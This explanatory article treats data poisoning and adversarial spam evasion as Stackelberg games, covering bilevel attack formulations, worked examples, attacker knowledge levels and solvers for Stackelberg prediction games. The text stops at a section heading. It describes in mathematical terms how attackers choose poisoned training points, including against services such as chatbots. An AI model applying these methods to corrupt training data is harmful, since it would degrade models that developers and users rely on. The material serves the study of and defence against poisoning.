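# Data poisoning as a Stackelberg game between attacker and learner

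## What does it mean to treat data poisoning as a Stackelberg game?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker corrupts some of the examples that the model's developer will collect, and the developer then trains on good and bad examples together. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. It used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on those messages would begin to reject legitimate mail too.

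The Stackelberg game comes from economics. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a second firm sees that output before choosing its own. The first firm can therefore plan around the second firm's reaction. Data poisoning follows the same order, since the attacker fixes some of the training data before the learner trains on the full set. An attacker who can predict the result of training can choose the data accordingly.

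### Training and its data

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $w$. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the model does on a set of examples $D$, so $L(D, w)$ is small when the predictions are close to the right answers. Training means searching for the parameters that minimize the loss on the training data. For an image classifier, the examples are pictures with labels, and the loss is high for pictures where the classifier gives the right label a low probability.

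A model with a low loss on its training data can still predict poorly on new data, so developers hold some examples back from training. They use validation data to check the model and adjust its settings during development, and test data to measure the finished model. Data is clean if no attacker has chosen or altered it.

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's overall accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because nobody can use a model that is bad enough. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also call it untargeted in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify a few inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its other predictions unchanged. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, so the attacker must also be able to alter inputs after training.

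### Leader and follower

The learner, in practice a company or research group, chooses the model's parameters by training. Many papers call it the "defender" or "victim". In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first, and the follower sees that commitment and responds. In the attacker-led game, the attacker commits to an action $x$, the poisoned data, and the learner responds with parameters $w$.

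A best response is a player's optimal action, given what the other has done. If the follower minimises a loss $f(x, w)$, its best response to $x$ is a $w$ that makes $f(x, w)$ as small as possible; call it $w_*(x)$. The leader maximises some other quantity $\ell$ and anticipates how the follower will respond, so it commits to an $x$ that maximises $\ell(x, w_*(x))$. That commitment and the follower's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

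A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by deviating alone. It is the usual solution for games in which both players move at once, and it can differ from the Stackelberg solution. In Stackelberg's model, the leading firm produces a large amount because its rival will then cut back. Once the rival has done so, the leader would earn more by producing somewhat less, so the pair of outputs is not a Nash equilibrium. The leader keeps its output high because it has committed to doing so.

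### The attacker's problem as a formula

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the attacker-led game as follows:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\; w), \qquad |D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_{tr}|$$

- $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, and $|D_{tr}|$ is the number of examples in it.
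- $D_p$ is the poisoned data, which is the attacker's move.
- $\varepsilon$ is the poison fraction, the number of injected points divided by the number of clean training points.
- $D_{tr} \cup D_p$ is the pooled set on which the learner trains.
- $\arg\min_w$ denotes the set of parameters with the lowest loss on that pool, and $w_*$ is the member of the set at which training ends.
- $D_v$ is clean validation data, on which the attacker scores the damage.

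The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each candidate $D_p$, the learner trains to the end and arrives at some $w_*$. The attacker then chooses the $D_p$ that gives the trained model the highest loss on $D_v$. This exact search is infeasible with a neural network, so attackers use gradient methods instead. An optimisation problem that has a second one among its constraints is called a bilevel problem. This one is awkward because $D_p$ affects the validation loss, which the attacker maximises, only through the parameters that training produces.

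The validation data stand in for the test data, which an attacker seldom has. Lu and colleagues split the clean data 70 to 30 between $D_{tr}$ and $D_v$. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that gave 42,000 training images and 18,000 validation images, and they measured the result on a separate 10,000 test images. Because the two players' losses are computed on different data, one player's loss need not equal the other's gain, as it would in a zero-sum game.

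The same formula covers other attacks if one changes the data used to compute the attacker's loss. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which studies regression models, computes this loss over untainted data in general for an indiscriminate attack and over only the points of interest for a targeted one. The formulation is still in use. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) sets up an attack on a simple linear classifier as a bilevel problem that represents a game.

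### A worked example: poisoning an average

Suppose the clean training data are 100 numbers with mean 0. The learner wants a single number $w$ to represent them and picks the one that minimises the sum of squared distances to all the points, which is their average. The attacker may add 3 points anywhere between −10 and 10, so $\varepsilon = 0.03$. If all three sit at $x$, the learner's best response is

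$$w_*(x) = \frac{100 \cdot 0 + 3x}{103} = \frac{3x}{103}.$$

Let the attacker's validation data also have mean 0. The mean squared error of $w$ on those data is their variance plus $w^2$, so the attacker wants $w$ as far from 0 as possible. The learner's response $w$ is proportional to $x$, so the best choice is an endpoint. Choosing $x = 10$ moves the estimate to 30/103, about 0.291, and $x = -10$ moves it equally far the other way. Either choice raises the validation error by 0.291 squared, or about 0.085. Placing the three points at different values would weaken the attack, since the average depends on their sum.

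The limits on $x$ matter as much as the number of points. If values must lie between $-B$ and $B$, the attacker can shift the average by at most $\varepsilon B/(1+\varepsilon)$. Without any limit, the attacker could move the average anywhere with a single point.

If the attacker and learner instead move simultaneously, the attacker has no reason to prefer one $x$ to another, because the validation error does not depend on $x$ for a fixed $w$. Every pair $(x, 3x/103)$ is a Nash equilibrium, including the harmless $x = 0$. The attacker prefers the endpoints only if it expects the learner to train on the poison afterwards.

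Some real systems resemble this toy example. A centroid-based anomaly detector raises an alarm at points far from the centre of its training data, and NIST lists such detectors among the targets of availability poisoning. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) applies the bilevel formula to a single poisoned point, with a lower and an upper bound on each of its features. In its two-dimensional illustration, the most damaging position is again far out, towards one corner. The paper also tests a fast rule that ignores the learner's response and puts the poison where examples of another class are densest. Against linear classifiers, this rule did about as well as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes better, so an attacker can do harm without finding the equilibrium.

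### Adding points and altering points

The formula assumes that the attacker can add new points but cannot change existing ones. Lu and colleagues prefer this threat model because it requires no break-in. An attacker can send corrupted samples to a service that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter, or can post them on the web and wait for someone to scrape them. Because all the clean data remain, poison makes up only half of the training data even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where there are as many poisoned points as clean ones.

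In the other threat model, the attacker perturbs the whole training set. Each example $(x_i, y_i)$, an input with its label, becomes $(x_i + \sigma_i,\, y_i)$, where the change $\sigma_i$ stays within a small bound so that a picture looks much the same. The learner trains only on the altered set, so the constraint in the formula becomes $w_* \in \arg\min_w L(D_p, w)$. An attacker would need access to the learner's database to do this, so the model better suits a data owner who wants to publish data but prevent others from training on them. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples, and the "attacker" here is the party protecting its property. Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 criticism that this protection offers "a false sense of security". *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) also treats this case as a Stackelberg game, and distinguishes it from attacks that add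 a small portion of poisoned data.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues illustrates how much depends on the choice. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and reached 94.95% accuracy on clean data. When they applied an existing method for unlearnable examples to 80% of the training data, accuracy was still 86.85%. At 100%, it fell to 19.93%. Leaving a fifth of the data clean preserved most of the model's accuracy, so the large accuracy drops reported for unlearnable examples don't indicate what injected points can do.

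Some variants fall between these two. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers attackers who make bounded changes to features or labels, and attackers who replace some training points with arbitrary ones.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker can lead only by predicting $w_*$, which requires some knowledge of the learner. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the target model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker has all of these except the test data, and a training-data-only attacker has only the training data. Lu and colleagues assume the training-only level because, they argue, test data are often proprietary and attacks based on the training data alone are weak.

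That is still a generous assumption. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system white-box, and justifies studying such attackers on the grounds that they show how a system performs in the worst case. *Exact Certification* goes further than most by assuming that the attacker knows the parameters at every training iteration and that poisoning doesn't change the order in which training runs through the examples. A real attacker who moves first cannot observe those parameters because they do not exist yet. At best, it could compute them, which would require the learner's data, code and random choices.

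An attacker with less information has to guess how the learner will respond. Cinà and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on them, designs the poison against the surrogate and hopes that it works on the real target. The leader then plays against an estimate of the follower's best response, so the formula gives the damage the leader expects, which may differ from the actual damage.

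According to Pujara and Sinha (2025) in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, the leader usually has complete knowledge of the follower's strategies, while the follower only observes the leader's decision and reacts. In data poisoning, the learner is the follower, and it observes the attacker's decision only in part, because it sees the pooled data but can't tell which points are poison. The formula has it minimise the loss on the pool as if every point were genuine.

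### When the learner has several best responses

In the averaging example, the learner has exactly one best response to any poison. When the follower has a single best response to every move of the leader, the bilevel problem reduces to an ordinary one in which the leader maximises or minimises a function of its own action (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026, *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*). When several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader cannot tell which one the follower will choose, and the problem is ambiguous without a rule for ties. The optimistic rule assumes that the follower picks the response most favourable to the leader, while the pessimistic rule assumes it picks the least favourable.

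A small example from *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) shows why it matters how the follower breaks ties. The leader picks $x$ to minimise $x^2 + y^2$, and the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$. The follower chooses $y = 1$ if $x$ is positive and $y = 0$ if $x$ is negative. At $x = 0$, every $y$ is equally good for the follower. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will then choose $y = 0$, so it plays $x = 0$ and gets a value of 0. A pessimistic leader assumes $y = 1$, which would give a value of 1, so it prefers a slightly negative $x$, where the value is only $x^2$. But it can always do better by moving $x$ closer to 0, so it has no best choice. Stein and Zemkoho point out that it is easy to find cases like this, where the optimistic problem has a solution and the pessimistic one does not.

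A tie breaks in a poisoner's favour when the learner ends up with the model that does worse on clean data. Ties are to be expected with neural networks, since a large network can often fit the same training set equally well with different parameters that behave differently on new inputs. Lu and colleagues' formula does not specify which of these parameters the attacker should expect. According to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025), the pessimistic rule is more common in game theory, while optimisation researchers have favoured the optimistic one because it is simpler to handle. Neither rule describes an actual training run very well, because the starting point and the order of the data determine which parameters result, regardless of whether they help the attacker. An attacker who assumes the optimistic rule will therefore tend to overestimate the damage.

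A best response is a global minimum of the loss, which neural-network training is not guaranteed to find. According to *A Sensitivity-Based Method*, accepting local minima or other stationary points instead will generally give a different solution from that of the original problem. The poison and parameters that an algorithm returns are therefore at best an approximation to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

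### What the game adds to the formula

Lu and colleagues concede that their game is equivalent to the bilevel problem used in earlier work on poisoning, but they defend the game because it makes clear the order in which the two sides act. This modest claim seems right. Calling the problem a game makes no attack stronger, but it requires an author to state who moves first and what each side sees and wants, so a reader can dispute each point separately.

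*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes data poisoning as a game between an attacker and a learner. The learner draws a clean training set. The attacker flips some of its labels, knowing the class of models the learner will choose from but not the loss function, the training procedure or the weights. The learner then fits a model to the altered set. The attacker wins if that model gives one chosen test point the label the attacker wanted, and otherwise the learner wins. The moves come in the same order as in Lu and colleagues' game, but the attacker has a different aim and knows much less.

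The order of moves is open to dispute. Lu and colleagues regard both orders as realistic, depending on whether the learner is aware of poisoning, and they report that the choice affects the results. The learner's aim is also open to dispute, because a learner who suspects poison has no reason to minimise the loss on the whole pool. It might discard outlying points before training, or give them less weight. In the averaging example, if the learner discarded everything beyond 5 in either direction, and this removed no clean points, an attacker at $x = 10$ would have no effect. An attacker who knew the rule would move its three points to 5 and shift the estimate by about 0.146.

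## Why does the learner lead in the Stackelberg prediction game?

The learner who discards every point beyond 5 has in effect moved first, because the attacker then places its points to suit that rule. Spam filtering often follows this order. An email provider trains and deploys a filter, and spammers then reword their messages until enough get through. Spammers can test their messages against the filter, but the provider had to train it before any of the new messages existed.

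Dalvi and colleagues published an early paper on adversarial classification in 2004, and later authors disagreed about who should move first. Liu and Chawla (2009) made the adversary the leader and the learner the follower. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, reversed the roles. In their Stackelberg prediction game (SPG), the learner commits to a classifier, and the adversary sees it and changes the inputs it will classify. Unlike a poisoning attacker, this adversary never touches the training data. One of their examples is credit card fraud, where fraudsters keep the size and number of their charges below the level that raises an alarm.

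The learner leads in this game because the provider has to deploy a spam filter without seeing the future spam it will face. Spammers can then learn something about the filter from each message it blocks.

### The two cost functions

Suppose the provider has $n$ past emails $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, which are $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A feature map $\phi$ turns each email into a list of numbers, for instance a 1 for each vocabulary word the email contains and a 0 for each word it doesn't. The classifier multiplies these numbers by its weights $w$ and adds them up. It blocks the email if the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$ is positive.

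The adversary turns each $x_i$ into an altered email $x_i'$. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and abusive, as this one player. They allow each email its own weight in the costs, but with equal weights, as in their experiments, the learner's cost $\theta_L$ and the adversary's cost $\theta_A$ are

$$\theta_L(w, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_L\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i'),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

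$$\theta_A(w, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_A\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i'),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i') - \phi(x_i)\|^2$$

The losses $\ell_L$ and $\ell_A$ measure how much each player dislikes a given score. A spammer dislikes high scores because the filter blocks those messages. The last term of $\theta_L$ penalizes large weights, as in most training of linear classifiers. The last term of $\theta_A$ penalizes moving data and grows with the squared distance between the old and new features, because a sales pitch no longer sells if its wording changes too much. A large $\rho_A$ therefore describes an adversary who can change the data only a little.

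Nobody has the future mail at training time, so the learner works out how the adversary would rewrite the emails already on file and trains on those altered emails $x_i'$ instead.

These formulas do not require one player's loss to be the other's gain. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail, and these goals are not exact opposites. Brückner and Scheffer think that a learner who prepared for the most harmful inputs imaginable would often be too pessimistic about what the adversary will do.

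For each $w$, let $R(w)$ be the set of altered emails that minimise $\theta_A$. The learner's problem is then

$$w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \max_{x' \in R(w)}\; \theta_L(w, x').$$

The formula takes a maximum because the learner applies the pessimistic rule when $R(w)$ contains more than one response. The model is the outer choice here and the data is the inner one, which reverses the order in Lu and colleagues' formula for poisoning.

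### How Theorem 1 removes the inner problem

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer's Theorem 1 identifies a class of games in which a formula can replace the adversary's optimisation.

Fix $w$ and consider a single email. The classifier responds only to the features of the altered email, so write $u_i$ for $\phi(x_i')$. The adversary's cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to $u_i$ is zero:

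$$\ell_A'(w\cdot u_i,\, y_i)\, w + \rho_A\,\big(u_i - \phi(x_i)\big) = 0.$$

Here $\ell_A'$ is the derivative of the adversary's loss with respect to the score. Rearranging gives

$$u_i = \phi(x_i) + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'(w\cdot u_i,\, y_i).$$

So the adversary shifts every email along the weight vector. Moving in any direction at right angles to $w$ would add to the penalty and leave the score where it was. The shift changes the score from $w\cdot\phi(x_i)$ to $w\cdot\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\|w\|^2$, and the learner can put this new score straight into its own cost:

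$$\min_{w,\,\tau}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_L\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i\big) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The bilevel problem has now become a single-level problem in which one player chooses everything, with $n$ equations as constraints. The maximum over $R(w)$ is also gone, because although different emails may share the best altered features, the classifier gives them all the same score, so it makes no difference to the learner which one the adversary sends.

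The simplest case is an adversary whose loss equals the score. Then $\ell_A' = 1$ and $\tau_i = -1/\rho_A$ for every email. With $\|w\|^2 = 1$ and $\rho_A = 2$, each score drops by 0.5, so a spam message that would have scored 0.3 scores −0.2 and gets through. The learner can allow for this by requiring spam to score further above zero than legitimate mail must score below it. Brückner and Scheffer show that with a standard loss for the learner, the game reduces to a known method, the support vector machine (SVM) with uneven margins. An SVM is a linear classifier trained to keep a margin between its boundary and the examples on either side. Here the required margin is $1 + \kappa$ for spam and $1 - \kappa$ for legitimate mail, where $\kappa = \|w\|^2/\rho_A$, or 0.5 in this example. As $\rho_A$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks to zero and the method approaches the ordinary SVM.

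The theorem assumes that the two penalties have the squared form shown above and that $\ell_A$ is convex with a continuous derivative. Because $\ell_A$ is convex and the distance is squared, the adversary has exactly one best $u_i$. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary whose loss is the negative of the learner's, because the two losses can't both be convex unless they are linear.

The theorem also assumes that the map $\phi$ is surjective, meaning that every point in the feature space corresponds to some possible email. This is harder to accept for text. An email either contains a word or doesn't, so no email has the features $\phi(x) + \tau w$ when these include a fractional value such as 0.3. The adversary in the theorem therefore has more freedom than a real spammer, and its response is best read as an approximation of the spammer's.

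The single-level problem is also not convex. Brückner and Scheffer show that sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for smooth constrained problems, can find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, though that point may be only locally optimal. This result requires the learner's loss to be twice continuously differentiable and the adversary's loss to be three times continuously differentiable. For their experiments, they instead used Ipopt, an interior-point solver.

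### The spam experiments

Brückner and Scheffer tested the game on four collections of email in chronological order. The largest held 169,612 messages that an email provider received between 2007 and 2010. From the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection, they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails for training, and repeated the draw 20 times. They split all the later messages into 20 successive periods and tested every filter on each. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

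In each of the 80 periods, a method won against another if it scored higher by a statistically significant margin. The next table gives the wins and losses of the SPG in which the adversary has a logistic loss and of a Nash version of logistic regression, which assumes that both players move at the same time.

| Opponent | SPG with logistic loss | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 72–0 |
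| Ordinary logistic regression | 57–5 | 72–0 |
| SVM for invariances | 30–18 | 40–6 |
| SPG with worst-case loss | 48–9 | 57–2 |
| SPG with linear loss | 23–10 | 33–17 |
| Each other | 16–14 | 14–16 |

Both methods clearly beat the ordinary classifiers. The gain was largest with small training sets. As Brückner and Scheffer raised the number of training emails towards 3,200, the gain shrank and the extra computing time grew. On the collection that covered only a few months of 2007, most methods did about equally well, probably because spam had little time to change.

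Brückner and Scheffer stress that the SPG with logistic loss is the only method with more wins than losses against every other. But it beat the Nash version in only 16 periods and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The Nash version also had the better record against the ordinary classifiers. These results are good evidence for taking an adversary into account, but hardly any evidence about who should lead. The senders also wrote all of these emails without having seen the filters under test, so none of them responded to the learner's move. The experiment measured how well a filter copes with a few years of change in spam, some of it due to other filters.

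Brückner and Scheffer also found that with $\rho_A = 4$, the model's adversary added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, but made only about 1.5 changes of each kind to the average legitimate one. At $\rho_A = 1024$, it made fewer than two changes to a spam message and none to legitimate mail. Since the penalty applies equally to both kinds of message, the difference comes from the players' interests, because sender and recipient both want legitimate mail to arrive.

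### The objection to an adversary who leads

Brückner and Scheffer reject the order of moves in Liu and Chawla's model, where the adversary leads. An adversary who leads must disclose how future data will differ from past data before the learner commits to a classifier. The learner can then minimise its loss on the altered data directly, which is a simple optimisation problem. Brückner and Scheffer write that this "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem".

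The objection is sound for spam that arrives after training. A spammer who published next month's template in advance would help the provider, who could train on that template before the messages arrived.

Poisoning is different because the attacker corrupts the training set, but the damage shows on clean inputs. In the averaging example, the learner only has to average 103 numbers, and solving that problem exactly moves the estimate to 0.291. Having an easy problem to solve doesn't help the follower if it is the wrong problem. The attacker also has to move first, because poison that arrives after training can't affect the trained model.

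The two orders of play belong to different attacks, so the argument for having the learner lead in the SPG is not an argument against having the attacker lead in poisoning. Regular retraining makes the two attacks harder to separate, because a message that a spammer writes to get past this month's filter may end up in the training data for next month's. For a learner who can keep adding the adversary's moves to its training data, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011) recommends a third model, in which both players move at once and the game repeats.

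### When both players move at once

Two years before proposing the SPG, Brückner and Scheffer studied simultaneous moves in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). In a later paper with Kanzow, they keep the same two cost functions and look for a Nash equilibrium. They argue that the Stackelberg assumption of a fully informed adversary is usually too pessimistic, because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full details of their defences.

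The Nash solution requires both players to know both cost functions, act rationally, and move without seeing the other's move. There must also be exactly one equilibrium. If there are two, and the learner plays its part of one while the adversary plays its part of the other, both may do arbitrarily badly. A learner who leads avoids this problem because the adversary sees the classifier and doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the learner chose. The learner still relies on the adversary to act rationally.

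Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable, the penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For uniqueness, they add that the two losses must have equal second derivatives and that the penalties must be large enough. A technical condition on the weights of individual emails holds automatically for the squared-distance penalty. For Nash logistic regression with equal weights, the requirement on the penalties comes down to

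$$\rho_L\,\rho_A \ge 1.$$

For example, if $\rho_A = 8$, the learner needs $\rho_L \ge 0.125$. Large penalties keep each player from reacting too strongly to the other, and strong reactions can produce several equilibria.

These conditions replace the ones in the 2009 paper, because Kanzow found a flaw in its proof in 2010. The proof split a matrix into a sum of two matrices and showed that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts. It then concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow in general.

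The revised condition is sufficient but apparently stricter than necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. Both reached the same equilibrium whenever the condition held, and even when the product of the penalties was too small by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

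Another of their experiments compared ordinary logistic regression with the Nash version, which prepares for an adversary who may not act. On the email provider's data, the ordinary version had an F-measure of 0.957 when the sender changed nothing, and the Nash version had 0.924. When a simulated sender made its equilibrium changes, the ordinary version fell to 0.912, while the Nash version had 0.925. The Nash version's disadvantage against a passive sender (0.033) was therefore larger than its advantage against an active one (0.013). On the mailing-list collection, the disadvantage was only 0.003 and the advantage was 0.018.

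The learner must also supply a value for $\rho_A$. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune it on emails from just after the training period, but its value had almost no effect on performance on those emails, although it did affect performance on later ones. They concluded that $\rho_A$ is difficult to estimate without labelled data from the future distribution or separate knowledge of the adversary. The SPG depends on the same parameter.

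### The least-squares case

The SPG becomes much more tractable when both players use squared errors, a case that Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding singled out in 2020. The learner predicts a number, and the adversary has its own target for that number. For example, an insurer predicts a customer's costs from details the customer reports, and the customer wants the prediction to be lower.

Let $y$ be the true value, $z$ the value the adversary wants the learner to predict, and $x$ the honest input. Given the learner's weights $w$, the adversary reports the $x'$ that minimises

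$$(w\cdot x' - z)^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\|x' - x\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the adversary's strength, so a large $\gamma$ makes changes cheap. The papers on solvers use the same letter for the reciprocal, the cost of changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x' = x + \gamma\,(z - w\cdot x')\,w$, which is again a shift along $w$. Multiplying both sides by $w$ and solving for the prediction gives

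$$w\cdot x' = \frac{w\cdot x + \gamma\|w\|^2 z}{1 + \gamma\|w\|^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction $w\cdot x$ and the adversary's target $z$. The target's share grows with the adversary's strength and with the size of the weights, because a model with large weights reacts more to a small change in its input.

With one feature, $w = x = 1$, $z = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the prediction is 1 before manipulation and $(1 + 1.5)/1.5$, or about 1.67, after it. The adversary stops well short of its target of 3 because changing the feature further would increase its penalty for altering the data by more than it would reduce its prediction loss.

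Now suppose the true value is $y = 1$. A learner who ignored the adversary would choose $w = 1$, which fits the honest input perfectly, and would end up predicting 1.67. A learner who leads chooses the $w$ that will give a prediction of 1 after the manipulation:

$$\frac{w + 1.5w^2}{1 + 0.5w^2} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad w^2 + w - 1 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w \approx 0.618.$$

The adversary responds by moving the input from 1 to about 1.618, so the learner predicts $0.618 \times 1.618 = 1$. If the adversary instead left the input at 1, the learner would predict 0.618 and be wrong only because it had prepared for an attack. The equation has a second root, $w \approx -1.618$, which does equally well, so even this small game is not a convex problem.

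Moving first gives the learner no advantage in this example. Its error is already zero, so it has no reason to change $w$ after seeing the altered input, and the Stackelberg solution is also a Nash equilibrium. With many data points, the learner can rarely reduce every error to zero, and the two solutions generally differ.

### Solving the least-squares game

The adversary's response has an explicit formula, so the learner can substitute it and minimise over $w$ alone. The resulting problem is difficult because $\|w\|^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but Bishop and colleagues found a way to reach the global optimum by bisection. They guess a value $q$ for the smallest possible loss, check whether any $w$ can achieve it, and then lower or raise the guess, halving the range each time. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with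 a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix. In the tests in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), bisection required solving about 30 of these programs per game.

Wang, Chen and colleagues avoided the search by making $q$ one of the variables, which left a single semidefinite program of about the same size. They then changed coordinates, which made most of the matrix diagonal and split the matrix constraint into many small ones. The result is a second-order cone program, which computers solve much faster.

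A different change of variables came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. Write $\alpha = \gamma\|w\|^2$ and define

$$\tilde w = \frac{2\sqrt{\gamma}\,w}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

These satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2 + \tilde\alpha^2 = 1$, so together they form a point on a sphere of radius 1. In the new variables the manipulated prediction is

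$$\frac{1+\tilde\alpha}{2}\,z + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\gamma}}\,\tilde w\cdot x,$$

which is linear, and the awkward fraction has disappeared. What remains is an ordinary least-squares problem on a sphere, close to one that numerical analysts have studied for decades. Solvers for it need only multiply the data matrix by vectors, so they can skip the zeros in sparse data.

The run times below come from artificial data. The 2021 and 2022 tests used similar computers but different settings for the penalty on changes, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

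| Method | 2021 tests: 1,000 examples, 2,000 features | 2022 tests: 1,000 examples, 2,000 features | 2022 tests: 5,000 examples, 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection (2020) | 7,496 s | – | – |
| Single semidefinite program (2021) | 178 s | – | – |
| Second-order cone program (2021) | 0.78 s | 1.75 s | 94.5 s |
| Least squares on a sphere (2022) | – | 0.06 s | 1.56 s |

Wang, Chen and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 20,000 times over bisection. This figure excludes an eigenvalue decomposition that the cone program needs, which takes about 0.41 of the 0.78 seconds in the table. Including it reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times. The sphere method's advantage over the cone program is larger on sparse data. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and one in a thousand entries nonzero, it took 0.24 seconds, against 1,082 seconds for the cone program.

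In April 2026, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, also proposed solving the problem on the sphere with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The algorithm keeps two copies of the solution and updates them in turn while pulling them together. It updates the first to reduce the squared error, ignoring the sphere, and keeps the second on the sphere. The first update solves a linear system with the same matrix every time, so the slowest part of the computation is done only once. Wei and colleagues report the same accuracy as earlier sphere solvers and shorter run times, especially for sparse data with many features.

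Their guarantee of a global optimum looks weaker than the title suggests. They prove that every limit point of the algorithm satisfies the first-order conditions, and argue that any such point must be globally optimal. But on a sphere, the point with the largest error also satisfies those conditions. The optimality conditions in the 2022 paper also require that $H + \lambda I$ have no negative eigenvalues, where $H$ is the matrix of the quadratic objective and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the sphere constraint. ADMM may well find points that meet this requirement in practice, but the first-order conditions alone do not ensure it.

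A global solution can also improve predictions. Wang, Chen and colleagues used data on 1,599 red wines and simulated producers who alter their measurements to obtain a higher quality score. The global methods had a lower average error than both ridge regression, which ignores the manipulation, and a general-purpose solver based on Brückner and Scheffer's formulation. However, all of these solvers take the adversary's target $z$ and strength $\gamma$ as given, and a real learner would have to guess both. They also don't help with a neural network that trains on poisoned data, because the follower's response is then an entire training run, and nobody has a short formula for that.

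### Several learners and several best responses

A spammer usually writes one message for many providers, so the wording depends on all of their filters. Tong and colleagues studied this situation in a 2018 paper on adversarial regression with multiple learners. Each learner's choice affects the others through the adversary. If one provider's filter becomes easier to fool, spammers may reword their messages to exploit it, and every other provider then receives the reworded messages.

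Brückner and Scheffer's definition includes a maximum over $R(w)$. Their theorem removes it by assuming a convex loss and a squared-distance penalty, which leave the adversary only one best set of features. Without those assumptions, a spammer may have several equally good ways past a filter, some much worse for the provider than others. Benfield and colleagues (2024 and 2025) therefore keep the maximum and treat the learner's problem as a pessimistic bilevel problem, but they can no longer use Theorem 1 to replace the adversary with one equation per email.

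## Can the game be treated as zero-sum?

One way to make the attacker-led game easier to solve is to give both players the same loss. The attacker then maximises exactly what the learner minimises:

$$\max_{D_p}\;\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, w)$$

Lu and colleagues call this the zero-sum reduction. It differs from their original formula only in that the attacker measures success by the loss on the training pool, including the poison, rather than on clean validation data.

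*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoning as a zero-sum game because the attacker wants a high test error and the learner wants a low one. But the learner can't see the test data, so it minimises its training loss instead. Treating the game as zero-sum in the training loss assumes that the attacker can use that loss as its objective too, and that the poisoned data that raises it most also does the most harm on clean data.

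### Why the zero-sum game is easier

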